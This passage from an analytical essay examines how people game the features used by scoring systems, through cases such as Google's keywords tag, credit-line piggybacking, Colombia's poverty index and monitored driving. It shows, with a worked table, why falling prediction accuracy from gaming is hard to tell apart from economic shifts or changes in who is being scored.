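| Keywords tag | Proxy | Site owners | Google's account, without figures | Google ignored it |
| Facts reported to mortgage investors | Mixed | Lenders | Old models predicted too few defaults | No single operator |
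| Answers in a poverty survey | Mixed | Probably local officials | Scores clustered just below the cutoff | Colombia redesigned the index |
| Monitored driving | Cause | Drivers | Misclassification can more than double | Researchers propose pilot studies |

None of these operators responded by restricting its predictor to causal features. Google dropped a feature that took no effort to fake and that it could easily do without. FICO kept one that was hard to fake and helped it score people with little credit history. Both decisions make sense if the operator weighs how easily a feature can be faked against how much information it carries. That reasoning is closer to the reasoning behind the Kenyan rule than to a causal criterion.

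The features that include real causes did not do visibly better than the proxies. But the table can't be used to rank the five features by how much accuracy they lost, because the measures aren't comparable. One is a simulated gain in score, another is a break in a distribution, and a third is an error rate.

### What the records cannot separate

A feature may start to predict badly because people are gaming it, because the economy has changed, or because the system is scoring different people. Either of the last two could produce the same fall in repayment, from 80% to 69%, that purchases of credit lines caused in the lending model.

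| Event | Everyone with a line | Low earners with a line | Everyone without a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 200 applicants buy access to a line | 69% | 49% | 40% |
| A recession lowers every group's rate by 11 points | 69% | 49% | 29% |
| 670 more low earners with genuine lines apply | 69% | 60% | 40% |

A bank that looked only at people with a line could not tell these events apart. The other columns distinguish them here, but only because the recession hits everyone equally and the new applicants differ in income, which the bank records. If the recession mainly hurt people with lines, or if the newcomers' relatives were less able to help them, the figures could look just like those produced by gaming. The subprime lenders' change of behaviour posed this problem, since it altered who got loans in ways the reported data did not show.

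Piggybacking became a business just as American mortgage defaults began to rise, which makes its effect especially hard to isolate. Avery and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fitch, a rating agency, that found authorized-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted. But about a third of borrowers with a score have such accounts, and the share is higher among people with long credit histories. Finding these accounts in defaulters' files is weak evidence of an effect unless they are more common there than in the files of similar borrowers who repaid.

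Selection is the biggest problem when people choose whether a system scores them. *Buying Data from Consumers* finds that safer drivers are more likely to accept monitoring, so monitored drivers would have fewer accidents than others even if monitoring didn't change how they drove. Comparing the same drivers during and after monitoring removes that difference, but not the effect of gaining experience. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* reports that customers drove more safely after joining a monitoring programme, but it follows only people who joined. Lee and colleagues used data from a randomized experiment, so they could separate the effect of monitoring from those of selection and experience.

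These cases are a biased sample, because researchers and journalists write about a feature when somebody has been caught exploiting it. A proxy that has worked for 20 years without trouble goes unreported. The five known failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail in use. The Indonesian census is informative partly because the researchers chose their questions before they knew whether anyone would lie.
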